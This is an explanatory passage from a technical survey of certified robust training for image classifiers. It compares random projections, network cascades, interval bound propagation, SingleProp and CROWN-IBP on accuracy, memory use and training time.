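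To keep the total chance of failure at 1% across the small MNIST network's 6,572 estimates, each estimate must be the largest of 10 geometric means, each computed from 200 columns and divided by 0.78. This takes 2,000 random columns for the input, more than the 784 vectors the exact calculation needs, so it saves nothing on MNIST. It could help with larger images because the number of geometric means grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates. The large network at 224×224 has 5.6 million estimates, and about 3,000 columns would replace 150,528 vectors.

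Another reviewer asked whether the median ever fails badly. Wong and colleagues measured its relative error on a random convolutional layer and a robustly trained one, using 10, 50 and 100 projections. In both layers, the errors were roughly normally distributed and narrowed as the number of projections grew, and there were no degenerate cases.

### Larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The lower memory use allowed Wong and colleagues to train networks more than ten times as large as earlier certified ones. They also extended the bound to residual networks, in which skip connections carry a layer's output past the next layers and add it back later. To do this, they derived a separate dual for each kind of operation, so a program can assemble the dual of a whole network automatically. Skip connections stay in the dual network but run in the opposite direction. A linear layer adds no slack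 to the bound, and a ReLU adds the same slack as before. Batch normalisation, which rescales and recentres activations, sometimes helped training converge but loosened the bound, because it moves the inputs of ReLUs towards zero, where ReLUs are most likely to be unstable.

The small network has the same layers as Wong and Kolter's MNIST network. The large one has twice as many convolutional layers, four in total, with 32, 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by two fully connected layers with 512 units each. The residual network has four blocks, whose layers have 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters.

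| Network | Dataset | Hidden units | Weights and biases | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | MNIST | 4,804 | 166,406 | 74 |
| Small | CIFAR-10 | 6,244 | 214,918 | 48 |
| Large | MNIST | 28,064 | 1,974,762 | 667 |
| Large | CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 2,466,858 | 466 |
| Residual | MNIST | 82,536 | 3,254,562 | 2,174 |
| Residual | CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | 4,214,850 | 1,685 |

On CIFAR-10, the large network has ten times as many hidden units as the small one and takes 9.7 times as long per epoch. The residual network has 1.7 times as many units as the large one but takes 3.6 times as long, so time per epoch depends on more than the number of units. Training the residual network for 60 epochs takes 28 hours.

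All networks in the next table used 50 projections, except the one marked "exact". A cascade is a sequence of such networks. Its robust errors are not valid guarantees, for reasons given in the next part.

| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Robust error | Clean error | Cascade: claimed robust error | Cascade: clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small, exact | 4.48% | 1.26% | – | – |
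| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 4.99% | 1.37% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 3.67% | 1.08% | 3.42% | 3.18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 43.10% | 14.87% | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 45.66% | 12.61% | 41.62% | 35.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 52.75% | 38.91% | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 46.59% | 31.28% | 38.84% | 36.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Residual | 46.11% | 31.72% | 36.41% | 35.93% |
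| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 79.25% | 72.24% | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 83.43% | 80.56% | 79.24% | 79.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual | 78.22% | 71.33% | 70.95% | 70.77% |

Projection raised the small MNIST network's robust error from 4.48% to 4.99%, but it also made it feasible to train a larger network, which had a robust error of 3.67%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the residual network had a robust error of 46.11%, or 53.89% certified accuracy, compared with 20% for the best earlier result. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was only 21.78%. The networks in the recent verification benchmark reach certified accuracies of 66.04% and 35.49% at these two radii.

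More capacity did not always help. At ε = 8/255, the large network did worse than the small one and misclassified 80.56% of clean images, in a task where random guessing gets 90% wrong. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues widened a simple network. Its robust error fell from 6.51% to 4.79% at eight times the original width, then rose to 5.27% at sixteen times, an increase they attributed to overfitting. Going from two convolutional layers to six lowered robust error from 5.28% to 4.20%.

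They also trained against ℓ2 perturbations, drawing the random numbers from a normal distribution instead of a Cauchy distribution. On MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the small network had 56.32% robust error with projections and 56.48% with the exact bound, so projection did not raise the error there. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, the residual network had 48.04% robust error. They chose these radii to give the ℓ2 ball about the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball, but their formula gives 62.5/255 for the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image. The radius they used matches 1,024 values, the number of pixels, so the CIFAR-10 test was easier than they intended.

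The largest dataset in the experiments is CIFAR-10. In a footnote, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this is ironic for a paper with "scaling" in its title, and say that they cannot yet scale to ImageNet.

### Cascades and their faulty certificates

Random projections make the bound practical to compute, but its term ε‖ν₁‖₁ still penalises the weights and drives many filters to zero. Wong and colleagues tried to get around this by training a cascade of networks. After training each network, they removed the training images it could certify and trained the next network on the rest. At test time, the cascade tries the networks in order and returns the label from the first one that certifies the image.

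The robust error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 appeared to fall from 46.11% to 36.41%, while the clean error rose from 31.72% to 35.93%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the large network's clean error rose from 12.61% to 35.24%. Clean error fell slightly only at 8/255. A cascade's robust and clean errors are close because later networks receive only the images that earlier ones could not certify.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every network's own certificate is true. Suppose the first network cannot certify an image x, but the second certifies it as a cat. The cascade outputs "cat" with a certificate. The first network may still certify another image x′ within the perturbation radius as a dog. The cascade then outputs "dog" for x′ without using the second network, so its certificate for x is false,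 even though the second network outputs "cat" for every image within the radius.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that looks for such switches and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained. The attack found adversarial examples for up to 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. In the worst case, accuracy under attack was 11% for a cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97%. A cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network. Some of the attack's successes may depend on how Mangal and colleagues define a cascade. When no network certifies an image, their cascade returns the last network's label, whereas the 2018 algorithm gives no certificate.

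*Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks* (Wong, 2020) adds a check to the algorithm, which withholds the certificate if a network disagrees with the first one before any network has certified the image. In the example, the first network's certificate for x′ covers x, so that network must also label x a dog, and the check would catch the conflict. With this check, certified images within the radius of each other always get the same label, although a perturbation can still leave the cascade without a certificate. The 2018 algorithm lacks the check, so the best valid robust errors from that paper are those of single networks: 3.67% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and 46.11% and 78.22% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255.

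## Interval bound propagation, which keeps two numbers per unit

Random projections reduced the storage for Wong and Kolter's bound to a few dozen numbers per estimate. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only two numbers per unit, a lower and an upper limit. Wong and Kolter had dismissed these intervals after seeing how wide they became in a random network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that training on intervals can produce weights that keep them narrow. Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev had trained networks on interval bounds earlier that year. Gowal and colleagues changed the loss, tightened the last layer and added a schedule that stabilised training.

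### Centres and radii

Each input value starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. A program can describe any interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The weights and biases of a layer, whether fully connected or convolutional, turn these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The absolute values appear because each input may lie at whichever end of its interval pushes the output furthest.

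Suppose one input lies in [0, 1], another lies in [1, 3], and a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂. The centres 0.5 and 2 give μ′ = −1, and the radii 0.5 and 1 give r′ = 2. The output therefore lies in [−3, 1], which is its exact range. A ReLU never decreases, so the program applies it to both ends and gets [0, 1]. It then computes a new centre and radius for the next layer. Working with the two ends throughout would take four matrix multiplications per layer instead of two.

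In the first layer, IBP gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's method. They differ from the second layer on because IBP treats the outputs of a layer as if they could vary independently.

### What intervals lose

Let x lie in [1, 3], and let two hidden units both compute ReLU(x). If the output is the first unit minus the second, it is always 0. IBP keeps only the interval [1, 3] for each unit, so it allows the first to be 1 while the second is 3, and its interval for the output is [−2, 2]. Wong and Kolter's bound gives exactly 0 because it carries the weights back to the input, where x − x cancels, but doing this takes a lot of memory.

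Gowal and colleagues avoided this loss in the last layer, where it costs almost nothing to do so. Computing an interval for each logit and then subtracting them would ignore everything the logits have in common. They subtracted the weights first. If w_y and w_j are the last layer's weights for the correct class and a rival, then

margin(j) ≥ (w_y − w_j)·μ + b_y − b_j − |w_y − w_j|·r.

If both logits depend on a hidden unit with the same weight, that unit now drops out of the margin.

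The loss uses worst-case logits, in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and every rival has its highest. Training minimises a mixture of their cross-entropy loss and the clean one:

loss = κ × (loss on the clean logits) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case logits).

On MNIST at ε = 0.4, merging the last layer and using cross-entropy lowered the small network's robust error by a combined 5.15 percentage points. Larger networks gained less, apparently because they could adapt to the looser bounds.

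### Three passes and three sets of activations

IBP adds about two forward passes to the ordinary pass on the clean image, one for the interval centres and one for the radii. The clean image needs its own pass because a ReLU can shift the centre away from the clean value. For example, if a unit's input is 1 on the clean image and lies in [−1, 3], the ReLU outputs 1 on the clean image, but its output interval is [0, 3], with centre 1.5.

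The backward pass needs the stored values from all three passes, so

peak training memory ≈ weights and optimiser state + 3B × stored activations per example.

Programs also store |W| and some temporary values, which changes the constant factor but not how memory use grows with input size. Memory use does not depend on ε or on how many ReLUs are unstable. The table applies this estimate to the networks used earlier, for one image at four bytes per value.

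| Network and image size | Ordinary activations | IBP | 50 projections | Exact convex bound, input values × units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, 28×28 | 19 KB | 58 KB | 1.3 MB | 15 MB |
| Same layers, 56×56 | 76 KB | 227 KB | 5.1 MB | 237 MB |
| Large CIFAR-10 network, 32×32 | 250 KB | 750 KB | 24 MB | 0.8 GB |
| Same layers, 224×224 | 12 MB | 36 MB | 1.1 GB | 1.8 TB |

Memory use grows linearly with the number of pixels for both IBP and random projections, but IBP needs much less memory per pixel. At 224×224, a batch of 50 images needs about 1.8 GB for IBP's activations, compared with 56 GB for the projections.

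Gowal and colleagues timed training of the small MNIST network on one Titan Xp graphics card. Each epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method using 50 projections.

### Certified results on small images

Gowal and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, whose CIFAR-10 versions have about 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden units. The conference version of their paper, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019), notes that Wong and colleagues' method would not scale beyond the medium network. MNIST training ran on a single V100 graphics card, while CIFAR-10 and SVHN training used 32 cores of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

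Gowal and colleagues checked each trained network twice, first using only the interval bounds and then using mixed-integer programming, an exact method, with a limit of ten minutes per image. If that ran out of time, they used a linear program instead, and if that failed too, they counted the image as an error. The last column gives their results for networks they trained with Wong and colleagues' method and checked the same way.

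| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Clean error | PGD error | Robust error, intervals only | Robust error, exact solver | Wong and colleagues' method, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.92% | 2.23% | 3.01% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.53% | 4.48% | 7.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.21% | 8.05% | 26.92% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 15.01% | 14.88% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 55.88% | 49.98% | 49.96% |
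| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 68.44% | 67.96% | 79.21% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 14.82% | 32.46% | 39.35% | 37.60% | 37.96% |

Interval bound propagation has its greatest advantage over the convex bound at large radii. Its certified accuracy is 91.95% on MNIST at 0.3, compared with 73.08% for the convex bound, and 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 20.79%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the two methods tie, and Wong and colleagues' own residual network did better than either, with 46.11% robust error. Gowal and colleagues also found the convex bound more effective at small radii.

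The 68.44% robust error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 took 3,200 epochs with batches of 1,600 images. A shorter run of 350 epochs with batches of 50 had a higher robust error of 71.70%. Zhang and colleagues reported that the 68.44% result also used some PGD adversarial training, so it may not reflect IBP alone.

### Why loose bounds can still train a network

In most rows of the table, the interval bounds come within two percentage points of the exact solver. But they certify little or nothing on an ordinary network. In *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021) applied them to a normally trained MNIST network with 99.09% clean accuracy and certified no test images at ε = 0.05.

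The difference comes from training, because wide intervals raise the worst-case loss and gradient descent therefore moves the weights towards values that keep the intervals narrow. Gowal and colleagues observed this in a small fully connected network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and 13 training points. At first, the interval box around the outputs was far larger than the set of outputs the network could produce, but it fit that set more closely as training went on.

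The adaptation uses up capacity. The trained filters were mostly zeros, as in Wong and Kolter's networks, and Gowal and colleagues concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network can represent. Larger networks therefore tend to do better. The intervals also overstate the robust error by 5.9 points at 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that this adaptation can succeed completely in a simple case, a two-layer ReLU network with two classes in which training changes only the first layer. If ε is small enough and that layer is wide enough, training with infinitely small steps will, with high probability, reach zero robust error on the training data. The intervals then certify every training example, so they match the network's true robustness on that data.

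Above a certain perturbation radius ε, the proof gives no guarantee for any network width. With everything else fixed, this limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^2.5 as the input dimension d grows, so it is at least about 17,000 times smaller for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not show that training must fail on large images.

### Raising ε gradually

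At the start of training the weights have not adapted, and the intervals can be so wide that the loss gives no useful direction. Gowal and colleagues therefore changed two settings as training went on:

- ε starts at 0 and rises linearly to its target. With ε = 0, the worst-case logits equal the clean ones, so training starts out as ordinary training.
- κ starts at 1 and falls linearly to 0.5 or 0, whichever gives the better result. The network first learns to classify and then gradually puts more weight on certification.

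Training on CIFAR-10 ran for 100,000 steps. Both settings stayed at their starting values for the first 5,000 and changed over the next 50,000. Without the schedule for ε, no network trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4 got above 11.35% accuracy, the score for labeling every test digit a 1. The final training radius was often larger than the test radius (e.g. 0.4 for a test at 0.3), because this made the networks more robust on new images.

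Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, worked out why the early phase is so unstable. Consider a layer whose units each take n inputs. Each input adds its width times the size of its weight, and with random weights, a ReLU removes half of the width on average. The average interval width therefore changes from one layer to the next by a factor of

(n/2) × (average absolute weight).

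They call this factor the difference gain. With a common initialisation, it equals √n/4 for a unit with n inputs, which is 6 for 576 inputs and about 45 for 32,768. The gains multiply across the hidden layers of Gowal and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network, widening the intervals more than 100,000-fold before training begins.

In a convolutional layer, n depends on the kernel size and the number of channels, so larger images don't change the gain. But in the first fully connected layer after the convolutions, n grows with the number of pixels, so doubling the side of the image doubles the gain. At 224×224, that layer's gain would be about 317. Larger images can therefore make IBP training harder to start, even when they fit in memory.

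Shi and colleagues found a second problem, which involves the ReLUs. Switching units off is an easy way to tighten the bounds, because a unit that is always off has the zero-width interval [0, 0]. A network with too many of these dead units cannot classify well, and a shorter training schedule makes the problem worse.

They made three changes:

1. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which sets the difference gain to exactly 1.
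2. They added batch normalisation after every layer, including the fully connected one that earlier networks had left out. It shifts the intervals towards zero, so fewer units are always off.
3. While ε was rising, they added two penalties. One applies when a layer's intervals become much wider than those at the input, and the other when active and inactive units contribute very unequally to a layer's mean and variance. Both fade to zero as ε reaches its target.

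The shift towards zero loosened Wong and colleagues' bound, but it helps IBP by counteracting the drift towards dead units. In one comparison by Shi and colleagues, about 91% of ReLUs were always off without batch normalisation and 76% with it.

The table shows how much each change contributed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when a seven-layer convolutional network was trained for 160 epochs with interval bounds only. Each figure is an average over five runs.

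| Training | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| IBP with batch normalisation after every layer | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| With the new initialisation as well | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| With the two penalties as well | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the total gain. The new initialisation did not help by itself, but adding it to the penalties lowered robust error from 66.34% to 65.58%. The best run reached a robust error of 65.03%, or 34.97% certified accuracy. It took about 2.6 hours on a single RTX 2080 Ti, compared with 45 GPU-hours for the 3,200-epoch IBP schedule. When a batch did not fit in the card's memory, Shi and colleagues processed it in parts and added up the gradients, which works because IBP computes each image's bounds separately.

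### Runs on 64×64 images

Gowal and colleagues also trained the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet, at a radius of 1/255, after shrinking the images to 64×64 pixels. They used a wide residual network with 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units, and trained it for 160 epochs on 32 TPU cores with batches of 1,024 images.

| Training | Clean error | PGD error | Robust error |
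|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 51.52% | 70.03% | – |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

The IBP network has 6.13% certified accuracy, well above the 0.1% that a classifier that always gives the same answer would score on this 1,000-class task. The exact solver was too slow for a network of this size, so true robust accuracy could be as high as the 9.12% measured under PGD.

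The run shows that IBP's memory use is manageable for a network with many more units than earlier certified networks. By the estimate above, 1.8 million units need about 22 MB per image, which is 22 GB for the whole batch, or 0.7 GB per core. The exact convex bound would need 68 GB per image just to link the input values to the units.

The run is much weaker evidence about images of realistic size. The network saw 56×56 crops, which have 9,408 input values, a sixteenth of the number in a standard 224×224 image. At full size, the same layers would need about 350 MB per image, or 11 GB per core for the same batch, which is large but feasible. Accuracy was a bigger obstacle than memory. The network misclassified 84% of clean images, while an adversarially trained network of the same design classified nearly half correctly. Training on the interval loss therefore caused most of the drop in accuracy,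 even though the radius was only one brightness step.

Later runs at this image size needed less hardware. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes a 240-epoch run on the same shrunken ImageNet with ε = 1/255. The run used tighter output bounds while ε was rising and ended with 60 epochs of pure IBP. The method ran on four graphics cards with 44 GB of memory in total.

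On Tiny ImageNet, Shi and colleagues reached 82.36% robust error (17.64% certified accuracy) at 1/255 in 80 epochs. The best earlier result was 84.14% in 800 epochs. Plain IBP with full batch normalisation reached 82.84% on the same 80-epoch schedule, so the initialisation and penalties lowered the error by only about half a point.

### Approximate intervals

Two variations on IBP train on numbers that are not strict bounds, as training with random projections does. One does this to save time and memory, and the other to get tighter intervals.

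Boopathy and colleagues' SingleProp method replaces the two extra passes with one. It assumes that each interval is centred on the unit's value for the clean image, which the ordinary pass has already computed, so the extra pass only propagates the radius v. For an unstable ReLU with clean input z, one version sets the new radius to (z + v)/2, the same as in IBP.

SingleProp's result is not a valid bound, because the interval's real centre can move away from the clean value. With centre z = 1 and radius v = 2, the ReLU's true output range is [0, 3]. SingleProp has the correct radius of 1.5 but keeps the centre at 1, so its interval is [−0.5, 2.5] and misses outputs above 2.5. On trained MNIST networks, Boopathy and colleagues found that the real centres were very close to the clean values, so the error was small in practice.

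By their count, SingleProp needs about twice the memory of ordinary training, compared with three times for IBP. On the large CIFAR-10 network, an epoch took 21.6 seconds instead of 43.7. They checked the finished networks with genuine interval bounds, and certified accuracy was usually a little lower than with IBP:

| Network and ε | IBP | SingleProp |
|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST, 0.3 | 84.82% | 82.93% |
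| Wide, MNIST, 0.3 | 89.35% | 87.59% |
| Small, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.99% | 24.51% |
| Large, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.68% | 21.94% |

Both methods used the short 350-epoch schedule on CIFAR-10, which explains why the IBP figures are well below Gowal and colleagues' 32.04%.

Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues (2019), in *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training*, tried to recover the cancellations that IBP loses. They treat a ReLU as always off if its upper limit is negative and as always on otherwise. This makes the network linear, so they can multiply the weight matrices together before taking absolute values. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) correctly comes out as 0.

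The method of Alsubaihi and colleagues can give invalid bounds because it treats an unstable ReLU as always on. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1] and the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the true range is [0, 1]. The method reduces the output to x − x and gives [0, 0], while IBP gives the loose but valid [0, 2]. Alsubaihi and colleagues proved only that their bounds enclose the true ones on average over random Gaussian weights, under further assumptions and for a large number of inputs.

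On a network trained on MNIST, their intervals were about 15 times narrower than IBP's. For 100 test images, these narrower intervals contained the whole true range at ε = 0.01 and 0.02, but at 0.03 they covered 97% of it on average and 63.5% in the worst case.

The tighter intervals let them train with fixed values of ε and κ instead of a schedule. However, multiplying the matrices requires a number for every pair of input value and hidden unit, for each image, so memory grows as it does with Wong and Kolter's bound. This was impractical for convolutional networks, so they used IBP's upper limits to decide which ReLUs to switch off, which left only the links between the input values and the logits to compute. They compared their networks with IBP-trained ones only on clean accuracy and PGD attacks, so their results don't include certified accuracy.

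## CROWN-IBP, which tightens only the final bound

Interval bound propagation needs little memory, but its bounds are so wide early on that training easily fails. Wong and Kolter's linear bound is much tighter at that stage, but it takes far more memory because the program has to compute it for every hidden unit. Zhang and colleagues combined the two in CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden units and a linear bound only for the margins at the output.

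### Lines carried back to the input

The linear bound comes from CROWN, a verification method introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Like Wong and Kolter's method, CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU with two lines and propagates these bounds from the output back to the input. It also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid.

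For ReLUs, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method differ only in the lower line. Wong and Kolter gave it the same slope as the upper line. CROWN uses a slope of 1 if the unit's upper limit u is larger than the absolute value of its lower limit ℓ, and a slope of 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lines. For a unit with limits −1 and 3, a slope of 1 gives an area of 2, Wong and Kolter's slope of 0.75 gives 3, and a slope of 0 gives 6.

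Carrying lines back to the input can recover an exact answer that intervals lose, even when a ReLU is unstable. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let the margin be ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x). Its true minimum is 1, at x = −1. The intervals for the two units are [1, 3] and [0, 1], so IBP allows the first to be 1 while the second is also 1. Its lower limit on the margin is 0, which is not enough for a certificate. In the backward pass, the first unit is always on and equals x + 2. The second has a negative weight, so its upper line, 0.5x + 0.5, takes its place:

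margin ≥ (x + 2) − (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x + 1.5 ≥ 1.

For deeper networks, the bound is usually somewhat loose. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* analyzes a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. Intervals give a lower bound of −56 on its output and the backward pass gives −42, while the true minimum is −33.

The linear bound can also be looser than the interval bound. If z lies in [−1, 3] and the margin is ReLU(z) + 0.5, intervals give the exact minimum of 0.5. CROWN's lower line has slope 1 here, so its bound is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Using slope 0 for every unstable unit makes the linear bound provably at least as tight as the interval bound. A later version, α-CROWN, optimises each slope, which takes more computation.

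### K rows instead of n

To find the hidden units' limits, full CROWN runs a backward pass from every hidden layer, as Wong and Kolter's method does. Zhang and colleagues compared the work for a network of L layers with n units each and K classes:

- An ordinary forward pass multiplies a vector by an n×n matrix in each layer, which takes O(Ln²) operations.
- Full CROWN carries n rows back from every hidden layer, one for each unit. A single step back takes O(n³) operations, and there are about L²/2 steps, so the total is O(L²n³), or about Ln times the forward pass.
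- CROWN-IBP gets the hidden units' limits from intervals, which takes about two forward passes. It then carries only K rows back from the output, in O(KLn²) operations, or K times the forward pass.

Training needs only lower limits on the margins, so CROWN-IBP also skips the upper half of CROWN's calculation.

Starting the backward pass at the output also suits convolutional networks better. Graphics cards have no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutions into one matrix, so programs for full CROWN expand at least one of them or store both in sparse form. CROWN-IBP starts from a small fully connected layer and can pass that layer's K rows through each convolution with the standard transposed convolution operation.

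The rows take up memory because the backward pass needs them to compute gradients. On a 32×32 image, a layer with 64 channels at full resolution has 65,536 units, so full CROWN needs a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix, about 4.3 billion values, to link two such layers. With ten classes, CROWN-IBP needs 0.66 million values for the same layer. The table gives the storage for one image at four bytes per value, counting zeros as stored values. The last column is for loss fusion, which reduces the K rows to one.

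| Image size and classes | Units in the layer | Full CROWN, between two such layers | CROWN-IBP | With loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32, 10 classes | 65,536 | 17 GB | 2.6 MB | 0.26 MB |
| 64×64, 200 classes | 262,144 | 275 GB | 210 MB | 1.0 MB |
| 224×224, 1,000 classes | 3.2 million | 41 TB | 12.8 GB | 13 MB |

CROWN-IBP's memory grows only linearly with the number of pixels, but also with the number of classes. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the number of pixels increases 49-fold and the number of classes 100-fold, so a single layer needs 4,900 times as much memory. That is 3.2 billion values per image, almost as many as full CROWN needs on CIFAR-10.

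### Starting with lines and ending with intervals

Zhang and colleagues found a reason to switch from the linear bound to intervals during training. They trained small networks with IBP and then certified them with three bounds. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the robust error was 10.68% with intervals, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's bound. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 73.34%, 82.68% and 91.44%. The linear bounds are much tighter on ordinary networks, but they did worse here because IBP had fitted the weights to intervals.

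Training with linear bounds also seemed to restrict the weights too much. Zhang and colleagues tracked the size of one layer's weights as ε rose from 0 to 0.3 on MNIST. The weights kept growing under CROWN-IBP, but under Wong and colleagues' method they did not grow, and they began to shrink at about ε = 0.2, when the robust error started to climb. On this small network, Wong and colleagues' method with 50 random projections also took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory.

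CROWN-IBP therefore mixes the two lower limits on each margin:

limit = β × (linear limit) + (1 − β) × (interval limit).

The IBP and linear bounds are both valid, so any mixture of them is valid too. In most runs, the linear bound's weight β fell from 1 to 0 while ε rose to its target, and training ended with pure IBP. The linear bound keeps the loss in a useful range early on, when the intervals are widest. By the end of the schedule, the two bounds were almost equal. Training needs the extra memory only until β reaches 0, but the graphics card must still have enough memory for that phase.

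The table compares the methods on the largest architecture Gowal and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues ran each method with three settings for the weight of the clean loss, and the table shows each method's result with the lowest robust error.

| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | IBP: clean error | IBP: robust error | CROWN-IBP: clean error | CROWN-IBP: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.75% | 1.17% | 2.24% |
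| MNIST, 0.2 | 2.12% | 4.75% | 1.82% | 4.13% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.12% | 8.47% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74% | 14.80% | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.22% | 55.19% | 28.48% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.97% | 78.12% | 66.06% | 76.80% |

The largest gain, at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, comes from the one setting in which β stayed at 1 throughout. CROWN-IBP's robust error there, 46.03%, is nearly the same as the 46.11% of Wong and colleagues' residual network, and its clean error is about three points lower. But the comparison with IBP at this radius overstates the benefit for training, because Zhang and colleagues certified the IBP network with intervals and the CROWN-IBP network with the tighter linear bound. Intervals had overstated the robust error of Gowal and colleagues' IBP network by 5.9 points at this radius, so more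 than half of the gap between the two methods may come from the looser certificate.

At 8/255, CROWN-IBP improved on IBP by about four points, mostly because it made training more stable. Shi and colleagues later did slightly better with a stabilised version of plain IBP that used no linear bounds, averaging 65.58% robust error. Zhang and colleagues' own tests are also evidence of this. They trained eight medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and with one loss setting the worst IBP network had 97.93% robust error, compared with 76.66% for the worst CROWN-IBP network.

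CROWN-IBP took between 1.5 and 3.5 times as long as IBP, well below the theoretical factor of ten, partly because it computes the linear bound only while ε is rising. Training the large CIFAR-10 network on four RTX 2080 Ti cards took 25 hours with CROWN-IBP and 11 with IBP. On one of the larger MNIST networks, IBP took 17 minutes, CROWN-IBP took an hour, and Wong and colleagues' method with 50 projections took almost 45 hours.

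### Loss fusion

Carrying one row backward for each class becomes impractical on datasets with hundreds of classes. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* removes the factor K with loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's output. Because the loss is a single number, the backward pass carries only one row.

The cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of S = 1 + Σ exp(−margin(j)). CROWN-IBP finds a lower limit for each margin and then puts all the limits into this formula. Loss fusion bounds S directly:

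1. Intervals give a lower and an upper limit for each margin.
2. The curve exp(−m) bends upwards, so the straight line joining its two end points lies above it everywhere between the limits.
3. Adding up these lines for all the rivals gives one weighted sum of the logits.
4. The program carries this one sum back to the input and takes the logarithm of the result, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

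If both calculations use the same limits on the margins, the fused bound is never higher than the separate one and can be lower. Suppose one margin is t and another is 2 − t, with t anywhere between 0 and 2. Each margin can be 0, so the separate limits give S ≤ 3 and a loss of at most 1.10, but no input makes both margins 0 at once. The fused bound replaces exp(−m) with the line above it, 1 − 0.432m. Adding the lines for the two margins cancels t and gives S ≤ 2.14 and a loss of at most 0.76, which is the true worst case.

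The same work produced auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that derives linear bounds for networks written in the PyTorch framework, so users don't have to derive them by hand for each architecture. It represents the network as a graph of operations, each with its own rule for passing a linear bound back to its inputs, much as automatic differentiation has a rule for each operation's gradient. The library has also been used to train certified language models. A Transformer that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with up to six words replaced by synonyms, reached 77.4% certified accuracy, compared with 76.6% for IBP.

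The next table shows measured memory and time per epoch on four GTX 1080 Ti cards, which have 44 GB in total. Batches held 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | IBP | Linear output bound, no fusion | Linear output bound, with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4.4 GB, 12 s | 7.1 GB, 22 s | 20.5 GB, 56 s | 10.3 GB, 33 s |
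| Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | 7.2 GB, 19 s | 13.5 GB, 44 s | out of memory | 22.0 GB, 75 s |
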